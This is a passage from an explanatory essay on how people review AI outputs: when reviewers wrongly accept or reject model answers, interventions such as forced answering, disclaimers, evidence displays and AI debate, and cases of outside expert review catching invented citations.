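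Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. Ben Shitrit and colleagues note that clinicians are expected, under legal and ethical frameworks, to oversee decisions made with AI, and clinicians interviewed for a study cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* regarded being able to overrule the AI as essential. But accountability doesn't require a person to decide every case again, because a hospital can be responsible for choosing a system, testing it and stopping it when it fails. A clinician's signature doesn't ensure control either. *From model failure to system harm* cites the argument that clinicians also need the knowledge, attention and authority to intervene. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

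### Why false rejections go unnoticed

People often find out when they have accepted a wrong answer, because a judge looks for the invented case or a program crashes, but they usually don't find out when they have rejected a correct one. If the solicitor deletes the chatbot's warning and nobody ever disputes the clause, she will never learn that the warning was right. If somebody disputes it years later, she may not remember the warning.

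Bentegeac and colleagues could count 93 unused correct suggestions because they had kept every suggestion and knew the right diagnosis for every case. A hospital normally has no record of the suggestions its doctors dismissed and no list of correct diagnoses to check them against.

A poor reviewer can look good if nobody checks the rejected answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer accepts 50, of which 47 are right. The organisation sees a 94% success rate, but not that 43 of the 50 rejected answers were also right. Accepting 50 answers at random would have produced about 45 correct ones, so the review added only about two.

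The reviewer also gets one-sided feedback. Accepting a wrong answer gives them a reason to be stricter, but they get no signal to be more lenient when they reject a correct one. For example, someone who stops using a model after one bad mistake won't see the correct answers it would have given later.

The risk of blame also encourages people to reject AI advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. A manager who acts on bad advice from an AI may have to explain why, while one who ignores good advice probably won't. Official guidance reflects the same concern about acting on bad advice. Kahn and colleagues quote a declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, that calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias.

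## Helping one reviewer check better

The best way to help a reviewer depends on what that reviewer lacks. The NASA scientists who didn't look up citations needed a reason to pay attention to them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is nearly always right needs a stricter standard for accepting its answers. The freelancers who couldn't tell whether a legal answer was wrong needed legal knowledge, or at least evidence they could understand.

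### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can write down an answer before looking at the AI's, then compare the two and decide. This makes them think about the question and records their view before the AI can influence it. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can continue. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

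Answering a question before seeing a language model's advice is weak protection against wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On the law-school questions, the advice was wrong half the time. When ordinary advice conflicted with their first answer, people followed it 66% of the time if it was right and 56% of the time if it was wrong, so they were still poor at judging when to change their answer.

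In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues compared seeing the AI's diagnosis first with making one's own diagnosis first. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. In both groups the AI also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of answering first. The AI alone scored 90%, so even if answering first helped clinicians catch its few mistakes, the average would barely show it. Still, there is no sign that answering first helped overall.

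The AI also copied the clinicians. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, researchers checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first, even though it was told to reason independently. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore leave their own diagnosis out of the request.

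The main drawback of answering first is that the reviewer has to do the task. Someone who needs 20 minutes to answer a legal question alone will save little time by asking a chatbot afterwards. Reviewers can also become defensive about their first answer, which may be one reason the clinicians in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial did not use about half of GPT-5's useful corrections.

### Pauses and prompts to think again

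A forced pause requires less effort from the reviewer. The screen delays the AI's answer in the hope that the reviewer will use the time to think. But users may take the wait as a sign that the AI is thinking. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds. About 45% of participants said the delays had little or no effect, and about 31% thought the AI was deliberating. Believing that the AI has thought hard may lead people to trust its answer more.

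Waiting can also discourage people from asking more questions. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used data from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22%. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes dropping a long-delay design because it mainly obstructed people. None of these findings shows whether a pause helps anyone catch an error.

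A prompt to argue against the AI at least gives the reviewer a task. Ghosh and colleagues tested two such prompts with 214 people, who reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers checked whether each person's written feedback mentioned the error.

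The assumptions group missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the what-if group, which missed the most. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. The abstract says the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is true only in comparison with the what-if prompt.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, instead found that the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45). It also found that people were more accurate on the tasks with errors, while the raw figures show the opposite. The researchers may have accidentally coded accurate feedback as inaccurate, which would explain both reversals. If so, the prompt more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Unless we know whether they made this mistake, we can't tell whether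 the prompt helped.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that made people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

Bo and colleagues tried to make people think by giving them an argument for an answer without stating the answer. On the law-school questions, this reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 37%. The share of correct advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 58%, but that drop could be due to chance. People took much longer with this method, especially on the jar task, where they had to finish the calculation themselves.

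### Warnings, confidence signals and incentives

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning with 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three ambiguous cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

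The students were already reluctant to follow the advice, so a warning had little room to lower their trust. The trial also can't rule out a fairly large effect, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. Since both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial could measure only how readily students followed the advice, not whether they were right to.

Bo and colleagues had more success with a disclaimer that encouraged people to verify the advice. On the law-school questions, people who saw it followed wrong advice 44% of the time instead of 56%, and correct advice 71% of the time instead of 66%. They took little extra time. Like any general warning, the disclaimer can help people tell correct advice from wrong advice only by making them look harder. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several comparisons, so it may have been due to chance.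 On the jar task, the disclaimer mainly made people follow all advice less, whether it was correct or wrong.

The researchers also tried highlighting words that GPT-4o had been uncertain about. This reduced how often people followed wrong advice on the law-school questions to 38%, but they followed correct advice only 52% of the time. One problem is that a model can be uncertain about which word to use, such as "large" or "big", without being uncertain about the fact. People who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right.

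Incentives and feedback can also make people check more carefully. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the two together helped people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, while money alone had a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz. Few workplaces can give such feedback after every decision.

### A traffic light for medical advice

A trial tested a signal that varied with the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to its registry entry, the trial involved a session of about 75 minutes and required at least 10 hours of training in using language models.

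The researchers randomly assigned some of the doctors to see two extra cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the registered rules, the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

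Reviewers who didn't know which doctors had seen the cues scored the doctors' reasoning in much the same way as in the same researchers' earlier trial. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the 14 points by which flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different models and the interval is wide.

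The score doesn't show whether the doctors made fewer false acceptances, fewer false rejections or both. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors gained about 15 points on each of the flawed ones. If the cues made them reject some sound advice and lowered their scores by 5 points on each of those three cases, they gained about 20 on each of the flawed ones. If green lights instead encouraged them to accept sound advice, they gained less than 15 on the flawed ones.

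When half the advice is wrong, a reviewer can also score higher just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, 60% of the reviewer's decisions are right. If the reviewer becomes more suspicious until c reaches zero, this rises to about 65%, even though the reviewer is no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. But if the model is right 95% of the time, the same change lowers the share of right decisions from 87% to about 65%.

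The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so by itself it could do little more than make the doctors more or less willing to accept advice in general, or prompt them to look harder. The light could help them tell wrong advice from right if it turned red more often for wrong advice. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

### When the checking models share the mistake

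One of the three models behind the light, GPT-5.1, was rating its own advice. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the researchers had introduced the errors, and GPT-5.1 might detect a mistake it wouldn't have made. In a hospital, the errors would be its own, so it would be more likely to miss them. The other two models might also miss them if they had learned the same error from similar medical texts.

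Suppose ChatGPT's advice is right 90% of the time, and the light turns green for 80% of the right recommendations. Each of the three checking models is fully confident in 20% of the wrong ones. If the models make unrelated mistakes, all three are fully confident in only 0.8% of the wrong recommendations, and about one green light in 900 is misleading. If they always make the same mistakes, all three are fully confident in 20%, and about one green light in 37 is misleading, but the doctor sees the same green light in both situations.

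*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when AI models discussed a question. In panels of seven judges that all used Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often (16.5% of the time) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels of different models, they abandoned wrong answers more often (27.8%) than correct ones (11.1%). This isn't a direct test of the traffic light, because these judges could read one another's arguments and the researchers had instructed them to hold particular beliefs. But it suggests that using different models can matter more than using many copies of one.

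Tests with planted errors can make a second model look more useful than it would be in practice. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI were more accurate, while people who searched the web were not. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers, so another AI was not especially likely to repeat them.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A reviewer who lacks knowledge may do better with evidence than with another opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI that helps people fact-check sentences written by Gemini. The AI splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict, so the researchers could show people only some of these parts.

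They focused on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. They ran ten experiments, each with about 72 people. People without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict.

The quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. They did no measurable harm when it was wrong, with accuracy at 61.5% without the quotations and 64.0% with them. The baseline figures in this breakdown imply an overall score of about 67%, not 69.3%, so the size of the gain is slightly uncertain.

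People who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, with 86% accuracy, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people the verdict with the AI's confidence also led them to accept too many wrong verdicts, even though the confidence scores were fairly accurate.

Of the nine kinds of help, only the evidence display significantly improved overall accuracy. Its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, so this result needs repeating. The benefit seems to depend on how much help people need. In a later round with more practised raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence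 made people less accurate.

Checking was slow even with the quotations supplied. In one follow-up, people rated about 15 sentences an hour, so a long chatbot reply could easily take an hour to check this way.

Other ways of directing people to evidence have had mixed results. Liao and Sundar's verification button made people less likely to accept false health claims, but the experiment included no true ones. Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers AI-written research questions, but these made no significant difference to accuracy.

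### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

Like fluency or length, a convincing explanation is a useful cue only if it comes with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and writes a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing explanation should raise a person's confidence in the answer only from 75% to about 76%. But if the person assumes that only 30% of wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, their confidence will rise to 90%.

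Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found this kind of imbalance among 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. A student who doesn't know the medicine can follow either explanation but can't tell which one leaves out an important fact.

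Explanations are more useful when people can check them. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Suppose a chatbot says that a tenant must give two months' notice. The tenant can check this in a minute if the chatbot quotes the clause and gives the page number, but would have to read the lease if it only explains how leases usually work.

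A quotation can also mislead, since it may leave out an exception in the next sentence, but the tenant can still find that sentence in the lease. DeepMind's researchers guaranteed that the quotations came from the web pages shown, so none were invented. An ordinary chatbot may not come with that guarantee.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to teach people which kinds of questions a model often gets wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 people and GPT-3.5, a model that is long out of date. Participants read 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

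Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied some of the lessons to questions they didn't fit.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because only two of six people recruited online in a trial run gave responses the researchers trusted. The study took each person up to 75 minutes, and the lessons might need replacing whenever the model changes.

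An earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues did not improve people's accuracy at answering questions with an AI's help. Stringham and colleagues suggest two reasons. The automatic method for describing the model's weaknesses may have produced poor descriptions. And a person may know that the AI is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

This kind of teaching may become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues searched a set of school mathematics problems for topics that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a person who learned to avoid that topic would still face most of GPT-4o's errors on these problems.

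### AI critics and debates

An AI critic lists the faults in another model's output so the reviewer knows where to look. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find errors in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Critics can also report faults that don't exist, and this matters more as the model under review improves. Suppose a critic finds a real fault in 80% of wrong outputs and reports a nonexistent one in 30% of correct outputs. If 95 of 100 outputs are correct, the critic raises 4 real alarms and about 28 false ones. A reviewer who believes them all will reject many correct outputs, and one who checks them all will spend most of their time on false alarms.

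In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a reviewer chooses between them. The reviewer sees the case against each answer, which a single adviser may leave out. Because an AI argues for each side, general trust in AI doesn't favour either answer, so if reviewers choose the right one more often than before, they have probably become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims before and after either a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream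 views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of conversations with the single adviser.

The single adviser was wrong about half the time, which makes it easy to beat. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do better with it than with debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most promising for questions where a model is unreliable or nobody knows how reliable it is. Debate also took time, averaging about 11 minutes per task.

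Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. The percentages imply that only about 92 people were in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With groups this small, the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some people could have improved just by abandoning a false belief and guessing again.

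People were more often right when they felt more confident after a debate. In a larger set of Carro and colleagues' data, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A reviewer could therefore accept the answers they feel sure about after a debate and withhold judgement on the others.

In DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, a one-round debate did not measurably change people's accuracy, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate. Debate also works only if one side argues for the right answer. The researchers ensured this by assigning the sides, but two chatbots may both argue for wrong diagnoses if neither has generated the right one.

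### Better discrimination or a change in trust

The table gives discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c) for the methods whose results allow us to calculate them. In the jar task, accepting the advice means moving more than halfway towards it. In fact-checking, accepting means giving the same verdict as the AI, even though people in this comparison did not see that verdict.

| Method and task | d′ without it | d′ with it | c without it | c with it |
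|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, law-school questions | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Disclaimer, jars | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Highlighted words, law-school questions | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Highlighted words, jars | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Unstated answer, law-school questions | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unstated answer, jars | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Quoted evidence, fact-checking | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

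Quoted evidence improved discrimination with little change in the threshold, at least for less practised raters. Pay with feedback did the same in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Debate probably improved discrimination on the COVID-19 claims, and the disclaimer may have done so on the law-school questions. Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated mainly made people less trusting, and on the jar task leaving the answer unstated also removed what little discrimination people had. Showing an AI's reasoning together with its verdict made people more trusting, whether or not the verdict was right.

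Teaching people about a model's weaknesses improved their predictions on some subjects and worsened them on others. The published results don't settle whether the assumptions prompt and the medical traffic light help reviewers check better. Qazi and colleagues plan to release their data, which should let other researchers compare the doctors' scores on the flawed and sound recommendations.

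## Review by outside experts

A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right, even after reading quotations or following a debate, can ask someone who knows the subject better to judge it. In external expert review, this expert works outside the organisation that produced or first accepted the output, and gains nothing if it turns out to be right. For example, a housing charity that drafts a guide to eviction law with a chatbot might pay a barrister to check it before publication.

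A second member of the charity's staff could also read the guide, but would probably rely on the same training notes and face the same deadline. An auditor of procedures would check whether the charity followed its own rules, such as having a manager sign off every page, but might pass a guide full of legal errors. In ordinary peer review, outside researchers advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper. They know the field, but they have to judge how new and important the work is as well as whether it is correct, and they may never look up the sources it cites.

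The charity wants an independent reviewer, someone whose mistakes don't come from the same beliefs, information or interests as the first reviewer's. A person who works elsewhere is more likely to be independent, but may not be. For example, a barrister who once trained the charity's staff may have taught them the misreading of the law that the guide now repeats.

### The argument for an outsider

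The case for external expert review rests on four premises:

1. Insiders miss errors because they lack knowledge or have a stake in the output.
2. Outside experts have the knowledge and don't have the stake.
3. Outside experts actually check the output.
4. The organisation acts on what they report.

If all four premises are true, outside review will reduce false acceptances, but a weakness in any one of them limits the reduction. Suppose an expert checks half of a report's claims and recognises 70% of the errors in them, and the organisation corrects 80% of the errors the expert finds. The review then removes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%, of the errors.

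### How much a second reviewer adds

Take the weaker reviewer from the earlier example of 100 answers, who accepts 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. A second reviewer now checks everything that the first accepted, and an answer passes only if both accept it. Then

share of wrong answers that pass = m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub>

where m<sub>1</sub> is the share of wrong answers that the first reviewer misses, and m<sub>2</sub> is the share of those missed answers that the second reviewer misses too.

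If the first reviewer misses 80% of wrong answers, adding a second with the same miss rate reduces the share that pass to 64% when their misses are unrelated. If both miss exactly the same errors, 80% still pass. If the second reviewer is instead an expert who misses 30% of wrong answers, 24% pass when the misses are unrelated.

It is optimistic to assume that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, because some errors are hard for everybody. In the worst case, the first reviewer misses every error that the expert misses, and 30% of wrong answers pass. That is still less than half of the 64% that pass two ordinary reviewers with unrelated misses, so in this example the expert's knowledge matters more than their independence. Independence matters more when the outsider is only slightly better than the insiders. If the expert misses 70% of errors, 56% of wrong answers pass when the misses are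 unrelated and 70% pass in the worst case.

Requiring two reviewers to accept each answer also increases the number of correct answers rejected. If each reviewer rejects 5% of correct answers and their mistakes are unrelated, the organisation loses nearly 10% of its correct answers instead of 5%. The table gives a false acceptance five times the weight of a false rejection, as before.

| Second reviewer | Wrong answers accepted | Cost, 80 of 100 correct | Cost, 95 of 100 correct |
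|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84 | 24.8 |
| Like the first, same mistakes | 80% | 84 | 24.8 |
| Like the first, unrelated mistakes | 64% | 71.8 | 25.3 |
| Expert, worst-case overlap in misses | 30% | 37.8 | 16.8 |
| Expert, unrelated mistakes | 24% | 31.8 | 15.3 |

With the more accurate model, adding a second ordinary reviewer makes the results slightly worse, because the extra correct answers that reviewer rejects outweigh the few errors they catch. The expert is still worth asking if the fee for 100 answers is less than about 8 or 9 units. An organisation can lose fewer correct answers by having the two reviewers look at the evidence together when they disagree, instead of rejecting the answer automatically.

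### Invented books in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an automated system for cancelling unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, read the 237-page report in August 2025. *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025) reports that Rudge didn't recognise any of the book titles in the references. He asked colleagues whether they had written the works listed under their names, concluded that an AI must have invented some of them, and emailed journalists.

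DEWR later released letters that include a list of errors a journalist had sent it. The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist, one of them on five pages. An article by Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but the report gave it the wrong title and used it to justify a principle of modular system design. According to the journalist, Carney's article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

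Anyone with a library catalogue could have found that Crawford's books were missing. The misuse of Carney's article was harder to spot, because someone had to know the article or read it. Rudge's knowledge also gave him a reason to start looking. A specialist expects to recognise most of the books in a report on their own subject, so a list of unfamiliar titles is a warning to them but not to a lay reader, who expects to recognise none.

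Deloitte told the Department of Finance that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR objected that nobody had told it AI was the cause and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Graell reports that Deloitte repaid this part of the A$439,142 total price.

An outsider caught the invented books, but the case only partly supports the premise about insiders. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", so we don't know whether its own staff would have missed the books if they had looked for them. A junior employee with a search engine might have caught them.

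It was also a lucky catch, because nobody had commissioned Rudge to check the report and he happened to know the people whose names were on the invented works. A single case that reached the newspapers can't show how often outsiders read a faulty report and miss the errors.

Deloitte then carried out what it called an "Independent Review", directed by its own Chief Risk Officer. The firm corrected the references and a faulty summary of a Federal Court case, and said the changes did not affect its findings. The people in charge worked for the firm whose findings were in doubt, so they still had a stake in the answer. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 with further corrections. The notice doesn't describe them, so they may have been trivial.

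### An expert-reviewed exam with wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing language models. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected the questions from specialists and had other experts review them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

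FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. This is evidence of what experts let through when they have little time for each item. It doesn't measure how well they catch a model's mistakes, because human specialists wrote these answers.

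The makers kept a question only if leading models failed to give the official answer. This made the reviewers' job harder because it raised the share of questions whose official answer was wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models miss the official answer on all 5 of those and on 19 of the other 95. Then 5 of the 24 questions kept, or 21%, have a wrong official answer. An organisation that sends an expert only the cases where its staff and its model disagree is also sending a batch with unusually many errors, and five minutes per case may not be enough.

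The makers have since run their own audits. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. The dispute is therefore partly about how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong.

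Those two figures also give a rough idea of how often a single expert rejects something correct. If the group's verdicts were right, 7 of every 25 questions that one dissenting expert would have flagged were sound.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists screened each question and several models attempted it before internal experts decided on it. The team accepted 641 questions unchanged, revised 1,170 and marked 689 as uncertain. A revision could fix an ambiguous question or a missing unit as well as a wrong answer, so the three-quarters of questions that were revised or marked as uncertain didn't necessarily have wrong official answers. The uncertain group includes questions on which the experts could not agree and others that needed knowledge the team didn't have.

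Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Anyone who used the original answers had been marking some correct answers wrong. However, the higher scores don't prove that every revision was right, because the experts could see the models' attempts. If the experts sometimes leaned towards a model's wrong answer, that would also have raised the scores.

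### Invented citations at an AI conference

Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ought to know that language models invent references. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, scanned 4,841 papers that the conference accepted in 2025, each of which at least three reviewers had evaluated. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented citations and gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, or about 1.1% of those scanned.

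Some of the false citations would have been hard to spot. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Another four gave a working link or identifier that led to a different paper, which might have reassured a reviewer who clicked on it. But two named the author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited "John Smith and Jane Doe". A reviewer could catch those without any expertise by looking at the reference list. These reviewers didn't use the knowledge they had, like the NASA scientists who didn't look up citations.

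Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, built a program to find invented references. It looks up every reference in several databases and searches the web for those it can't find. They estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two references that are probably invented, and that the share is similar at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies nearly 300 papers with invented citations at six conferences on language processing.

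The estimate of one in twenty is more than four times GPTZero's figure, even though GPTZero counted papers with just one invented citation. Differences in method could explain the gap. GPTZero published 100 cases its staff confirmed by hand, out of the hundreds it says it found, while Russinovich and colleagues count probable cases and include citations of real papers with largely wrong author lists. On either count, the problem affects a small minority of papers, and usually fewer than 1% of all references.

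None of these counts measures the share of invented citations that reviewers caught. Reviewers may have caught many more in rejected papers, most of which aren't public. The placeholder names that remained in papers after review suggest that at least some reviewers never read the references, but they don't show how many.

The NeurIPS board instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, according to a statement quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). The board added that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have asked a model to format a reference from a partial description. This is a fair defence of the experiments in these papers, whose results don't depend on the reference list. It is weaker where a paper relies on an incorrect reference to support a claim, because readers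 can't use that reference to check the claim.

Workload is a likely reason for the failure. The main NeurIPS track received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 in 2023. If a paper has 50 references and each takes a minute to look up, a reviewer needs 50 minutes to check them all, and three reviewers would each repeat that work. The program that Russinovich and colleagues built cost about four cents a paper in one large scan. At that price, checking every 2025 submission to the main track would cost about $860.

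Software can check whether a source exists, which leaves the expert more time to check whether it supports the claim. A program would have flagged the nonexistent books that the Deloitte report attributed to Crawford. It would have passed Carney's article if the report had given the correct title, and only someone familiar with the article's argument would have seen that the report misused it.

GPTZero is an outsider, but it benefits from finding errors because findings like these advertise its product. Its chief executive told Goldman that ICLR, another large AI conference, has hired the company to check future submissions. An outsider who profits from finding errors may report too many, just as an insider may report too few. GPTZero partly addresses this problem by publishing all 100 citations with its reasons, so a sceptical author can look them up.

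### How far experts agree with one another

An organisation that hires one expert gets one opinion, and another expert might have disagreed. The Unjournal, which pays specialists to evaluate research in economics and social science, usually asks two people to rate each paper. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with those of GPT-5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. The model received each paper once, with the same guidelines as the experts.

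They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For overall quality, the correlation between two experts was 0.43 in the main table, though a chart in the same paper gives 0.38. The correlation between GPT-5 Pro's ratings and the experts' average ratings was 0.52 across 45 papers.

An average is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. After correcting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues estimated the model's agreement with a single expert at 0.44, about the same as the agreement between two experts. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for agreement between experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

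| What the raters judged | Expert with expert | GPT-5 Pro with experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Contribution to knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 |

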